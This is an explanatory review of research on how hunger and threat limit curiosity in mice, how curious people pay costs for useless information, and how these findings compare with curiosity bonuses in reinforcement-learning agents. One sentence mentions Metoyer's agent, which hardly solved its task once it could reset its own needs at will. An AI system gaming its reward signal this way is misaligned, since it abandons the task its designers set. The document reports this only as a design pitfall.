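In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested thirsty mice with a "monster", an object that was more frightening than a toy block but never hurt them. The mice had to leave a shelter to fetch water. When a mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster charged back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returned to the shelter.

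All 24 mice crossed the line the first time, and most then fled without drinking. In later trials they increasingly turned back before the monster moved. Over several days, they collected water more often again, but they still ran home faster than they did without the monster.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged but not when the mice drank. In a neighbouring region, dopamine responded mainly to the water. Mice with larger dopamine responses to the monster avoided it more, with a correlation of 0.69 across 19 animals.

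Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with hungry and well-fed mice, using a toy dinosaur head and drops of liquid food. With the dinosaur head present, the well-fed mice collected almost no food, while the hungry mice collected more and reached it sooner. But the amount of food collected is a poor measure of courage, because the hungry mice had also collected more when the head was absent.

The length of each trip is better evidence. Hungry and well-fed mice spent the same amount of time in the arena per trip when the monster was absent, but the well-fed mice spent significantly less when it was present. Hunger apparently changed how the mice responded to the threat as well as how much they wanted the food. Kamath and colleagues didn't record dopamine in this test, so they don't know whether the same mechanism was responsible.

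### Fasting, anxiety and fear

Other experiments on fasting use places that mice tend to avoid, such as the middle of an open box or a raised walkway without walls. In *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2019) found that mice spent more time in the middle of the box after fasting for 24 hours. Mice that fasted for 12 hours ate much more when given food but didn't spend more time in the middle, so appetite alone isn't enough to make a mouse bolder.

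Activating AgRP neurons also made well-fed mice spend more time on the open walkways, and inhibiting them made fasted mice spend less.

Dopamine is probably only one of several ways AgRP neurons affect behaviour. *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation* (Dodt, Widdershooven et al., 2024) studied a brain region that receives signals from both AgRP neurons and the amygdala, which is involved in fear. After a night without food, the share of cells in this region that responded to AgRP neurons rose from about 4.5% to 12%, and signals from the amygdala weakened. Mice that lacked neuropeptide Y, a chemical that AgRP neurons release, didn't show these changes and didn't become less anxious in order to eat.

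Hunger can reduce some fearful behaviors in mice while increasing others. In *Exploratory drive, fear, and anxiety are dissociable and independent components* (2021), Heinz, Schöttle and colleagues restricted the food of ordinary mice and of mice bred for high anxiety. Both kinds then spent more time on open walkways and less time in the stretched posture mice use to assess risk. But after contact with a small, erratically moving robotic beetle, the hungry mice ran away more often than well-fed mice did.

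This seems to conflict with the monster test, in which hungry mice were braver. But those mice had to approach the monster to reach their food, whereas mice in the beetle test gained nothing by staying close. A hungry animal might accept danger only when doing so could lead to a meal. The experiments differ in many other ways, though, and neither tested this explanation.

Heinz and colleagues also ran a statistical analysis of 18 measures of behaviour and identified three components, which they interpret as approach, avoidance and the resolution of conflicts between them. They had set the number of components to three in advance to match an existing theory, so finding three does not independently support that theory. Hunger increased both exploration and flight from the beetle, which is stronger evidence that exploration and fear are separate.

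Exploring also uses energy that a starving animal might do better to save, but mice don't seem to save it, at least during the first day without food. In *Modulation of foraging-like behaviors by cholesterol-FGF19 axis*, Huang, Maier and colleagues (2023) found that a 24-hour fast made mice walk and rear up more, but only in the dark. Mice are naturally active at night and feel less anxious in the dark, so this suggests that hungry mice are still selective about when they take risks.

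Signals that an animal has eaten can make it less willing to enter exposed areas. When Huang and colleagues infused FGF19, a hormone that the gut releases after meals, into the brains of mice, the mice entered the middle of an open box less often. They covered the same total distance, so the hormone had not made them less active.

### Why some mice stay away

Even well-fed mice approach new things. Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022), in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, filmed 26 mice with a new object. At first, every mouse approached cautiously, kept its tail behind it, and then retreated. Some mice later became confident and exposed their tails, while others never did.

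Mice with a larger dopamine response in the tail of the striatum spent less time near the object and took longer to expose their tails. When Akiti and colleagues destroyed the neurons that supply this dopamine, mice became bolder but still began with cautious visits, so the initial caution must have at least one other source.

Akiti and colleagues explain these patterns with a reinforcement-learning model that predicts threat instead of reward. The model gives an unfamiliar object an initial threat value based on how large, loud or otherwise striking it is, then corrects that value with experience. The idea of an initial value comes from reward shaping, where a potential can act as the agent's initial estimate of future reward.

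A simplified version shows how a harmless object can cause lasting avoidance. Suppose the predicted threat starts at B at the object and at zero on the path towards it. Nothing bad happens on any visit, so the prediction at the object falls by 10% each time. Meanwhile, the prediction on the path moves a tenth of the way towards the one at the object. After n visits, the predicted threat on the path is

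0.1 × n × 0.9^(n−1) × B

The predicted threat on the path rises at first, as the mouse learns that the path leads to the object, and falls once the object has proved harmless. Suppose the mouse stays away if this prediction exceeds 0.5. With B at 1, the prediction peaks at 0.39 after nine visits, so the mouse keeps visiting and the predicted threat eventually disappears. With B at 2, the prediction reaches 0.58 after four visits. The mouse then stops visiting, so it never learns that the object is harmless.

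A mouse that stops exploring too soon may avoid a toy block forever. Cohen and colleagues describe the opposite danger for agents that never stop exploring.

### A simulated mouse with a belief about danger

*Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* (Shen and Dayan, 2025) models the behaviour of the same 26 mice with an artificial agent that has a curiosity bonus and a separate belief about predators. At each step, the agent can stay in a nest, visit the object cautiously or visit it confidently. A confident visit collects the bonus faster but makes the agent less likely to escape if a predator detects it.

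The bonus comes from a limited pool, which shrinks while the agent is at the object and slowly refills while it is in the nest. The agent also believes that the danger increases during a visit. At step τ, the probability of detection is

h(τ) = 1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂)…(1 − θ_τ)

where each θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent estimates from experience. If θ is 0 for the first step and 0.1 for each later one, the danger is 10% at the second step, 19% at the third and 27% at the fourth. Going back to the nest resets it. The agent therefore makes short visits and retreats, as the mice do. Each visit without a predator lowers its estimates of θ, which makes longer visits worthwhile.

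The agent can also give extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose a visit has a 95% chance of being worth 1 and a 5% chance of being worth −10. The average is 0.45, so an agent that maximizes the average will go. An agent that averages only the worst 10% of outcomes gets −4.5 and stays in the nest.

Shen and Dayan classified 12 of the mice as brave, 5 as intermediate and 9 as timid, and adjusted the agent to match each one. The simulations reproduced much of the timing, length and frequency of the visits. For the timid mice, the bonus ran out before the agent had learned that the object was safe. Because the pool kept refilling, the agent still made occasional cautious visits. The model predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually become confident, but the experiment was too short to test this.

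A good fit is fairly weak evidence for the model, since the model has nine adjustable numbers per mouse and Shen and Dayan fitted it to averages over a few phases of behaviour. The fit also couldn't show whether timid mice expected more danger or were more averse to risk, because different beliefs about danger could explain the behaviour equally well without any difference in risk aversion.

The study is also limited as a test of a safer artificial agent. The object contained neither food nor a predator, so the agent had no task to neglect and faced no real danger. The agent also had no hunger. Shen and Dayan showed that a separate belief about danger can produce mouse-like caution, but they didn't test whether it would help an agent survive or earn more task reward.

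### Whether bold explorers die sooner

Wild animals also approach danger to inspect it. Shen and Dayan cite studies in which fish from waters with many predators inspected predators more often than fish from safer waters did, but kept a greater distance, avoided the area in front of the predator's mouth and approached in larger groups. Squirrels that live alongside a predator also stay further away from it than squirrels that don't. Adolescent gazelles inspect cheetahs more than adults do.

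The fish stayed curious under greater danger, exploring more often but more carefully. These comparisons cover only behaviour, so they don't show whether bold explorers die sooner than timid ones.

Even if they do, boldness could still be worth the risk. Suppose a hungry mouse has a 10% chance of starving if it stays at home, and a 4% chance of dying if it goes out to look for food. Going out is the better choice, although a predator may kill it. For a well-fed mouse with a 1% chance of starving, the same trip would be a mistake. Shen and Dayan also suggest that a population may benefit from having both bold and cautious animals, since the cautious ones can learn by watching the bold ones.

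### Comparing the mouse with a fixed bonus weight

The usual artificial agent maximizes r + λb with a fixed λ. A rough equivalent for a mouse would be

r(h) + λb − μ(h)c

where h is how hungry the mouse is, r(h) is the value of food, c is the predicted threat and μ(h) is the weight the mouse gives to that threat. This is only an illustration, and none of the researchers tested it as a model.

The dopamine experiments suggest that hunger reduces the effect of the threat, either by lowering μ or by making c fade faster. Suppose a new object has a weighted bonus λb of 0.5 and a predicted threat c of 1. A well-fed mouse with μ at 0.8 gets a total of −0.3 and stays away, while a hungry mouse with μ at 0.3 gets 0.2 and approaches. If the mice predict no threat, both get 0.5.

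A designer can't produce this pattern by changing only λ. A higher λ would make the agent approach the threatening object, but it would also make every harmless novelty more distracting. Hunger may raise λ too, since the hungry mice in Heinz and colleagues' experiment explored more in several ways, so the two effects are probably less separate in real animals.

Hunger can also end a distraction by making food more valuable. In the earlier example of a constant source of bonus, with λ at 0.02 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, staying at the source forever is worth 2, while a task reward of 1 that is 20 steps away is worth 0.83, so an agent with a fixed weight never leaves. If the task reward grew by 0.01 with every step the agent went without it, an agent that compared the two options at each step would leave after about 140 steps. Automatic methods such as EIPO also change the balance between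 bonus and task reward during training, but they respond to lost task reward, not to a growing need.

A novelty bonus can make a dangerous state attractive, like the skull in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In a mouse, an unfamiliar object produces both an urge to investigate and a prediction of danger. A designer could imitate this by subtracting a penalty for predicted danger from the agent's reward. The reward would still be a single sum, but the agent would have to estimate danger separately, before it had suffered any harm.

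Retreating is useful for a similar reason, since a short visit lets a mouse learn something about an object while limiting its exposure. An agent that maximizes an ordinary bonus has no reason to leave early unless leaving increases its future reward. Leaving does increase future reward for Shen and Dayan's agent, because the danger grows during a visit and resets in the nest.

Habituation is the closest match between animal exploration and curiosity bonuses. A count-based bonus fades with repeated visits, and so does the dopamine response to a new object. When Akiti and colleagues put a familiar object in an unexpected place, mice were cautious again at first but soon became confident. This is a little like the reset of an episodic bonus, although the mice clearly benefited from their earlier experience.

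Habituation may not protect animals from noise any better than it protects agents. Kutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which mice sought out highly variable sights or sounds even when there was nothing to learn from them. The preference persisted, and even grew, after the mice became familiar with the stimuli. Mice may well be susceptible to a version of the noisy-TV problem, and hunger or danger, rather than boredom, could eventually draw them away.

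### Where the comparison breaks down

Evolution tuned the balance between curiosity and fear over many generations, as animals that got it badly wrong tended to leave fewer offspring. A designer who adds a hunger variable and a threat signal to an agent has to choose their strengths some other way. That means tuning at least two numbers instead of the single weight λ, which is already hard to set.

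The animal's controls also suit the conditions in which they evolved. The threat signal depends heavily on how striking something is. In Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues' experiment, a small monster caused less dopamine release and less avoidance than a large one. Relying on how striking something is makes sense as a first guess about predators, but it would be a poor guide to a small, silent danger. An agent that worked the same way might avoid a noisy but harmless machine and walk off a ledge.

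An ordinary agent also has no body whose needs could control its curiosity. A robot's battery is perhaps the nearest equivalent, and a robot that took greater risks as its battery ran down would be copying the mouse. The mouse risks only its own life, and it could also starve if it stayed at home. Whether the same behavior is desirable in a robot depends on what the robot could damage.

An artificial need can also fail in ways hunger rarely does. Metoyer's agent had three needs that grew over time, but it hardly ever solved its task once it could reset them at will. A mouse normally can't switch off its hunger without eating, so its hunger stays tied to something that keeps it alive.

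## When human curiosity works against the person's interests

Hunger and fear help limit a mouse's curiosity. People in a laboratory are usually fed and safe, so experiments can show how they behave when little limits their curiosity. In several of these experiments, volunteers gave up time, money or comfort for information they couldn't use.

### A noisy TV for people

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, put a version of the noisy TV inside a maze of 61 states, each shown as an image on a screen. Three images were goals, and in each of the rest participants clicked one of three disks to move on. Six images formed a path to the goals, and two were traps from which people had to start the path again.

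The remaining 50 images were the noisy TV. One disk in the fourth image of the path led to one of the 50 at random. From there, two disks led to another random image, and the third always led back to the path.

Participants had to reach a goal five times. The researchers told them that the three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and paid them for each goal they reached. In practice, each person could find only one of the three, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about 1 in 100 million. The researchers chose the value of the reachable goal at random. Of the 57 people they analysed, 21 kept finding the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal.

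Once people had found their goal, they could return to it or look for a better one. The less their goal was worth, the longer they searched and the larger the share of moves they spent among the random images. The 2-franc group searched about as long in the fifth episode as in the second. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random images, although they already had the best goal.

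Modirshanechi and colleagues consider it economically rational for the 2-franc group to keep searching, but think the group explored the random part too much. The group also searched no less as the potential gain shrank. At the start of the second episode, someone with the 2-franc goal could still earn up to 8 extra francs by finding the 4-franc goal and returning to it every time. By the start of the fifth, the most they could gain was 2 francs.

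People had some excuse, since they couldn't easily rule out a hidden exit. Seeing all 50 random images takes about 220 random moves on average, and trying every disk in each takes longer. But the images all worked the same way, so people could have generalised after trying a few. Simulated agents that sought information gain did lose interest.

The researchers also excluded four people for apparent inattention because they took more than three times their group's average number of actions in the later episodes. Three of the four had the 4-franc goal. Extreme curiosity would also lead to very long searches, so the published results may understate how much people with the best goal explored and overstate the difference between the groups.

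### Whether the participants were lost

People might have wandered among the random images because they didn't know the way back to the goal. To check this, Modirshanechi and colleagues gave them a sheet of images at the end and asked them to draw the connections. The sheet included one of the random images and one image that wasn't in the maze.

At least 75% of participants drew each link on the path from the traps to the last image before the goal, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path. The researchers scored each map by the share of real links drawn minus the share of false ones, so guessing would average 0 and a perfect map would score 1. The average was about 0.56 in the 2-franc group and about 0.44 in the 4-franc group, so the people who searched longest didn't have worse maps.

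About 28% of participants correctly connected the random image to the fourth image of the path, and nobody connected the unfamiliar image to it. Half of those who connected them correctly had never made that move, so they must have worked out that the random images belonged together.

People who drew a map at the end may not have known the route at the start of the second episode, so some of their early searching may have been an attempt to find the way. This is less plausible for the fifth episode, when the 2-franc group was still searching just as long.

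### Why novelty fitted best

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted reinforcement-learning models to the clicks. Each model kept one set of values for money and another for a curiosity bonus, and chose actions by a weighted sum of the two. The weights could differ between the three groups, much as a designer might change λ. The bonus was novelty, surprise or information gain. The novelty of image s was −log p(s), where p(s) is the share of moves so far that led to s. Surprise also depends on the current image and the disk clicked.

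Suppose someone has made 200 moves and has seen the fourth image of the path 20 times and a particular random image twice. Using natural logarithms, the novelty is 2.3 for the path image and 4.6 for the random image. Each random image stays fairly rare however long the person explores, because 50 images share the visits to the random part. The surprise of landing on one of these 50 equally likely images also stays high, at about 3.9. Novelty and surprise therefore both attract people to the random part, but novelty also attracts them to rarely seen images that they can reach with a perfectly predictable click.

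Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted the models to two thirds of the participants and tested them on the rest. The novelty model best explained most people's choices in all three groups, with information gain second. It predicted more than 40% of clicks in the first episode and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. But it has 27 adjustable parameters, and the researchers treat it as a summary of behaviour that may not match what happens in people's heads.

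Novelty seeking had helped people in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) gave 12 people a maze of ten images and a goal, with no random part. The participants first reached the goal after 118 actions on average, whereas random clicking would have taken about 10,000. They had seen the images nearest the goal least often, so seeking novelty led them towards it.

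Other experiments have separated novelty from uncertainty about rewards. Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, asked 15 people to choose repeatedly among four landscape pictures, each with its own unknown chance of paying £1. The researchers had shown them half of the pictures beforehand, without revealing anything about the payoffs. In the model that best fitted their choices, people initially valued a new picture at 41 pence and a familiar one at 37 pence.

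In *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* (2023), Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues had 122 people aged 8 to 27 search for coins in hiding places. When two places had about the same expected value, participants chose the newer one 58.7% of the time but the one with the more uncertain payoff only 46.2% of the time. The attraction to novelty was similar at all ages, while adults avoided uncertainty more than children did. This fits the maze result, because a person drawn to new things for their own sake may keep exploring after there is nothing left to learn.

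### Evidence that people follow learning progress

Other studies suggest that people can notice when they have stopped learning. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), 55 people played a game with three cartoon characters that hid behind a hedge. Players guessed where a character would reappear and could switch to another character at any time. They received no reward and no instructions about how to find the characters.

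Players were more likely to switch characters when their predictions had stopped improving, as estimated by a model of their learning. They then tended to pick a character that was less familiar or that offered more expected progress. Novelty had the larger effect on this choice, though this effect weakened over time. One character's hiding places were much more scattered than the others'. Players didn't get better at predicting that character, and they liked it least.

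In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) had 382 people guess which of two foods a monster preferred, and told them after each guess whether they were right. Three families of monsters followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth had random preferences that were impossible to learn. After 15 practice guesses with each family, participants made 250 more with whichever families they chose.

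The researchers told about half of the participants to learn as much as they could about all four families for a test. This group made 36.9% of its guesses on the random, unlearnable family, above the 25% expected by chance. The others, given no learning goal, made 23.4% of their guesses on it, which isn't clearly different from chance. So neither group as a whole avoided the random family.

Differences between individuals are better evidence for learning progress. Ten and colleagues modelled how attractive each family was as

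U = w₁ × (recent share correct) + w₂ × (recent improvement)

where w₁ and w₂ are weights fitted to each person's choices. Someone who gets half their guesses right on the random family will see no lasting improvement, so a positive w₂ gives them little reason to stay. A negative w₁ makes errors attractive, and the person may stay for the same reason that an agent with a prediction-error bonus watches static.

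Among people whose choices depended mainly on improvement, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those drawn mainly to errors. The researchers didn't assign people to these strategies, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. For more than 70% of participants, a model that included both improvement and errors fitted better than a model with either alone.

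### How the results may fit together

The three experiments gave people different reasons to explore and different signs that they were getting nowhere.

| Study | Reason to explore | Feedback | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirshanechi and colleagues | Possible higher pay | None before the goal | 50 different images |
| Ten and colleagues | A test, or no set goal | Right or wrong after each guess | One family of monsters |
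| Poli and colleagues | No set goal | Actual position after each guess | One character's hiding places |

An external goal can make people persist. The 2-franc group knew that better goals existed, and the monster players preparing for a test had instructions to learn about every family. Nobody had told either group which part was random, so as far as they knew, giving up early could have meant missing something important.

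Feedback probably mattered too, because a monster player who keeps getting half the answers wrong can see the lack of progress, while a person in the maze gets no score for understanding it. The maze also kept showing new pictures, whereas the cartoon character looked the same every time. People may therefore be fairly good at leaving noise that looks familiar but much worse when it looks new.

None of these studies varied the goal, the feedback and the novelty separately, so this explanation is tentative. The 4-franc group provides a partial test, because its members had no better goal to hope for. They explored the random part less than the other groups did, but some still explored it, so the promise of money can't be the whole reason. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare them to people who keep scrolling through social media, though the experiment didn't test that comparison.

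### Accepting electric shocks

People sometimes accept pain as well as delay to satisfy their curiosity. *The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) reports four experiments in which people could expose themselves to something unpleasant for no apparent benefit. Two of the experiments used pens rigged to give a 60-volt shock, according to Pacific Standard's *Aren’t You Dying to Know What This Story Is About?*.

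Scientific American's *Curiosity Is Not Intrinsically Good* describes an experiment in which 54 students each waited alone in a room with pens, some of which gave a shock when clicked. The 27 students who knew only that some pens would shock them clicked more pens and got more shocks than the 27 who knew which ones would. Later experiments found the same pattern with the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard and with photographs of repulsive insects.

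Both groups had to wait, so comparing them helps rule out boredom as the full explanation. But the groups were small, and no one appears to have published an attempt to replicate the pen experiment directly.

The evidence from a related experiment is mixed. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people could give themselves no shock, a mild one, a strong one or one of random strength. They showed no clear preference for the random shock, although curiosity about uncertain outcomes would predict one. But a large majority tried all four options, and many later said they had been curious. Fewer people shocked themselves in a second study, where they could try each strength beforehand. This suggests some people wanted to know what the shocks felt like and lost interest once they did.

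Lau, Ozono and colleagues made the trade-off explicit in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger* (2020). Participants watched a magic trick, then saw a wheel showing their chance of winning a gamble, between 17% and 83%. If they gambled and won, they might learn the secret of the trick. If they lost, they could expect a shock at the end of the session. On other trials the prize was food, and the researchers had asked participants to arrive hungry.

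In the first experiment, with 32 people, participants gambled more often when they were more curious about the trick and less often when a shock was more likely. The same was true in a second experiment with 29 people and in brain-scanning experiments with 61, about half of whom saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks. When participants accepted a gamble, whether for knowledge or for food, they showed more activity in the striatum, the region where hunger changes the dopamine response in mice.

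People apparently understood the risk they were taking, even when they were curious. In the second experiment, they estimated their chance of winning before each decision. Their estimates followed the wheel's odds and didn't depend detectably on their curiosity. For the magic tricks, the data favoured no effect of curiosity on the estimates by about 175 to 1.

### Paying to find out what they missed

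*The Lure of Counterfactual Curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama, 2021) studied information that was likely to be bad news. Players chose how many times to pump up a balloon, from 1 to 12, and earned points for each pump unless the balloon burst. They knew that each balloon had a random limit. After each round, they could find out how many pumps the balloon could have taken.

If a player pumps five times and the balloon survives, its limit is equally likely to be any number from 5 to 12, so there is a 7 in 8 chance that the player could have won more. Learning the limit doesn't help with the next balloon, because each balloon's limit is independent.

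The researchers ran five experiments with 30 people each and varied what it cost to look. The table shows how often people looked after a successful round.

| Cost of looking | Share of successful rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% |
| Pressing keys rapidly, no bonus pay for points | 56% |
| Pressing keys rapidly, bonus pay for points | 46% |
| Waiting 5 seconds | 44% |
| 5 points | 18% |

Each pump was worth about 50 points on average, so five pumps earned about 250. Looking took away 5 points, or 2% of that, yet people looked in fewer than a fifth of the rounds. The experiments also recruited from different groups, so the deduction may not explain all the differences between them.

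People felt worse after looking than after choosing not to, by about a third of a standard deviation. The more they had missed, the worse they felt and the more they pumped the next balloon. On average, this lowered their chance of keeping the points, though the overall effect of looking on later results was very small. Players had been slightly too cautious at first. Five pumps earn an average of 3.08 times the value of a pump and six earn 3.23, so a small increase could help, but a large one usually hurt.

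Some players may have wrongly believed that the limits would help them in later rounds. FitzGibbon and colleagues therefore ran a larger, preregistered experiment with only one round that counted. Of the 216 people whose balloon survived, 153 (71%) accepted a 30-second wait to see what they had missed. Their mood fell by 113 points on a 400-point scale, compared with 21 points among those who didn't look. This replicated the earlier result, but the same team ran both experiments.

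### Whether the choice is a mistake

An agent that watches static instead of finding the exit has failed by the standard its designer set. A person has no designer to set that standard and may simply want to know how a trick works, in which case paying for the answer is no more irrational than paying to see a film.

Choices alone often can't show whether someone is seeking reward or information. *Decoding reward–curiosity conflict in decision-making from irrational behaviors* simulates an agent choosing between an option that never pays and one that pays half the time. An agent seeking only reward picks the second option, and so does an agent seeking only information, because the outcome is uncertain. A choice that looks irrational if only money counts can also make sense if information has value.

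A person can feel worse after learning something and still have been right to look. Suppose they value knowing it at 4 and correctly expect bad news to reduce their comfort by 3. Looking is a good choice. If they expect a loss of 1 but the actual loss is 5, looking is a mistake caused by a bad forecast.

Not knowing can also be unpleasant. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* found that people were more curious about uncertain lotteries but less happy about them. So someone who looks may feel bad, but still better than if they had been left wondering. The balloon experiments mostly compared people who chose to look with people who chose not to, and the second group may have been less bothered by not knowing.

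A fairer comparison would withhold the answer at random from people who had asked for it. Two of the balloon experiments nearly did this. Players had to press keys fast enough to pass a threshold that varied randomly, and in about a tenth of cases they failed and saw nothing. FitzGibbon and colleagues left these rounds out of their analysis of mood because the players hadn't received the information, but these rounds could help show whether wanting to know and not finding out feels even worse.

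Curiosity can also be a good habit that fails in particular cases. Fitzgibbon and Murayama (2022), in *Counterfactual curiosity*, suggest that people seek information about what might have been partly because it can improve decisions in the long run. Always checking the alternatives could still be worthwhile even if some checks are useless, especially in an experiment designed to make the information useless.

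One test that would help distinguish a mistake from a preference is to correct any false beliefs and see whether the behaviour stops. In the one-round balloon experiment, most people still wanted the information even though they had no later round in which to use it. In the magic experiments, participants judged the risk accurately and gambled less as it rose. Both results look more like a preference than a misunderstanding.

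Sensitivity to drawbacks is weaker evidence, because people with a compulsion may also give in less often when the drawbacks are larger. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* found that expecting to spend more effort on an answer didn't make people less curious about it. Together with the balloon results, this suggests that larger drawbacks may stop people from acting on their curiosity without weakening the urge.

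When Hsee and Ruan asked participants to predict, before choosing, how they would feel about their choice, the participants clicked less and felt happier overall (Medical Xpress, 2016). This is the best evidence here that people who accept unpleasant outcomes to satisfy their curiosity are sometimes making a mistake by their own standards. It isn't conclusive, because participants may have taken the question as a hint that clicking was unwise, and people care about more than happiness.

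None of these experiments let people decide in advance whether the tempting option should be available, which would be a stronger test. If someone would pay to have the pens removed but clicks them when they are there, a taste for knowledge alone can't explain the conflict.

In the picture maze, the researchers could tell people with the 4-franc goal that the 50 random images lead nowhere, and offer to let them leave at once with full pay. Those who left had probably explored earlier because they misunderstood the maze, but it would be hard to call it an error if others stayed to look at more pictures.
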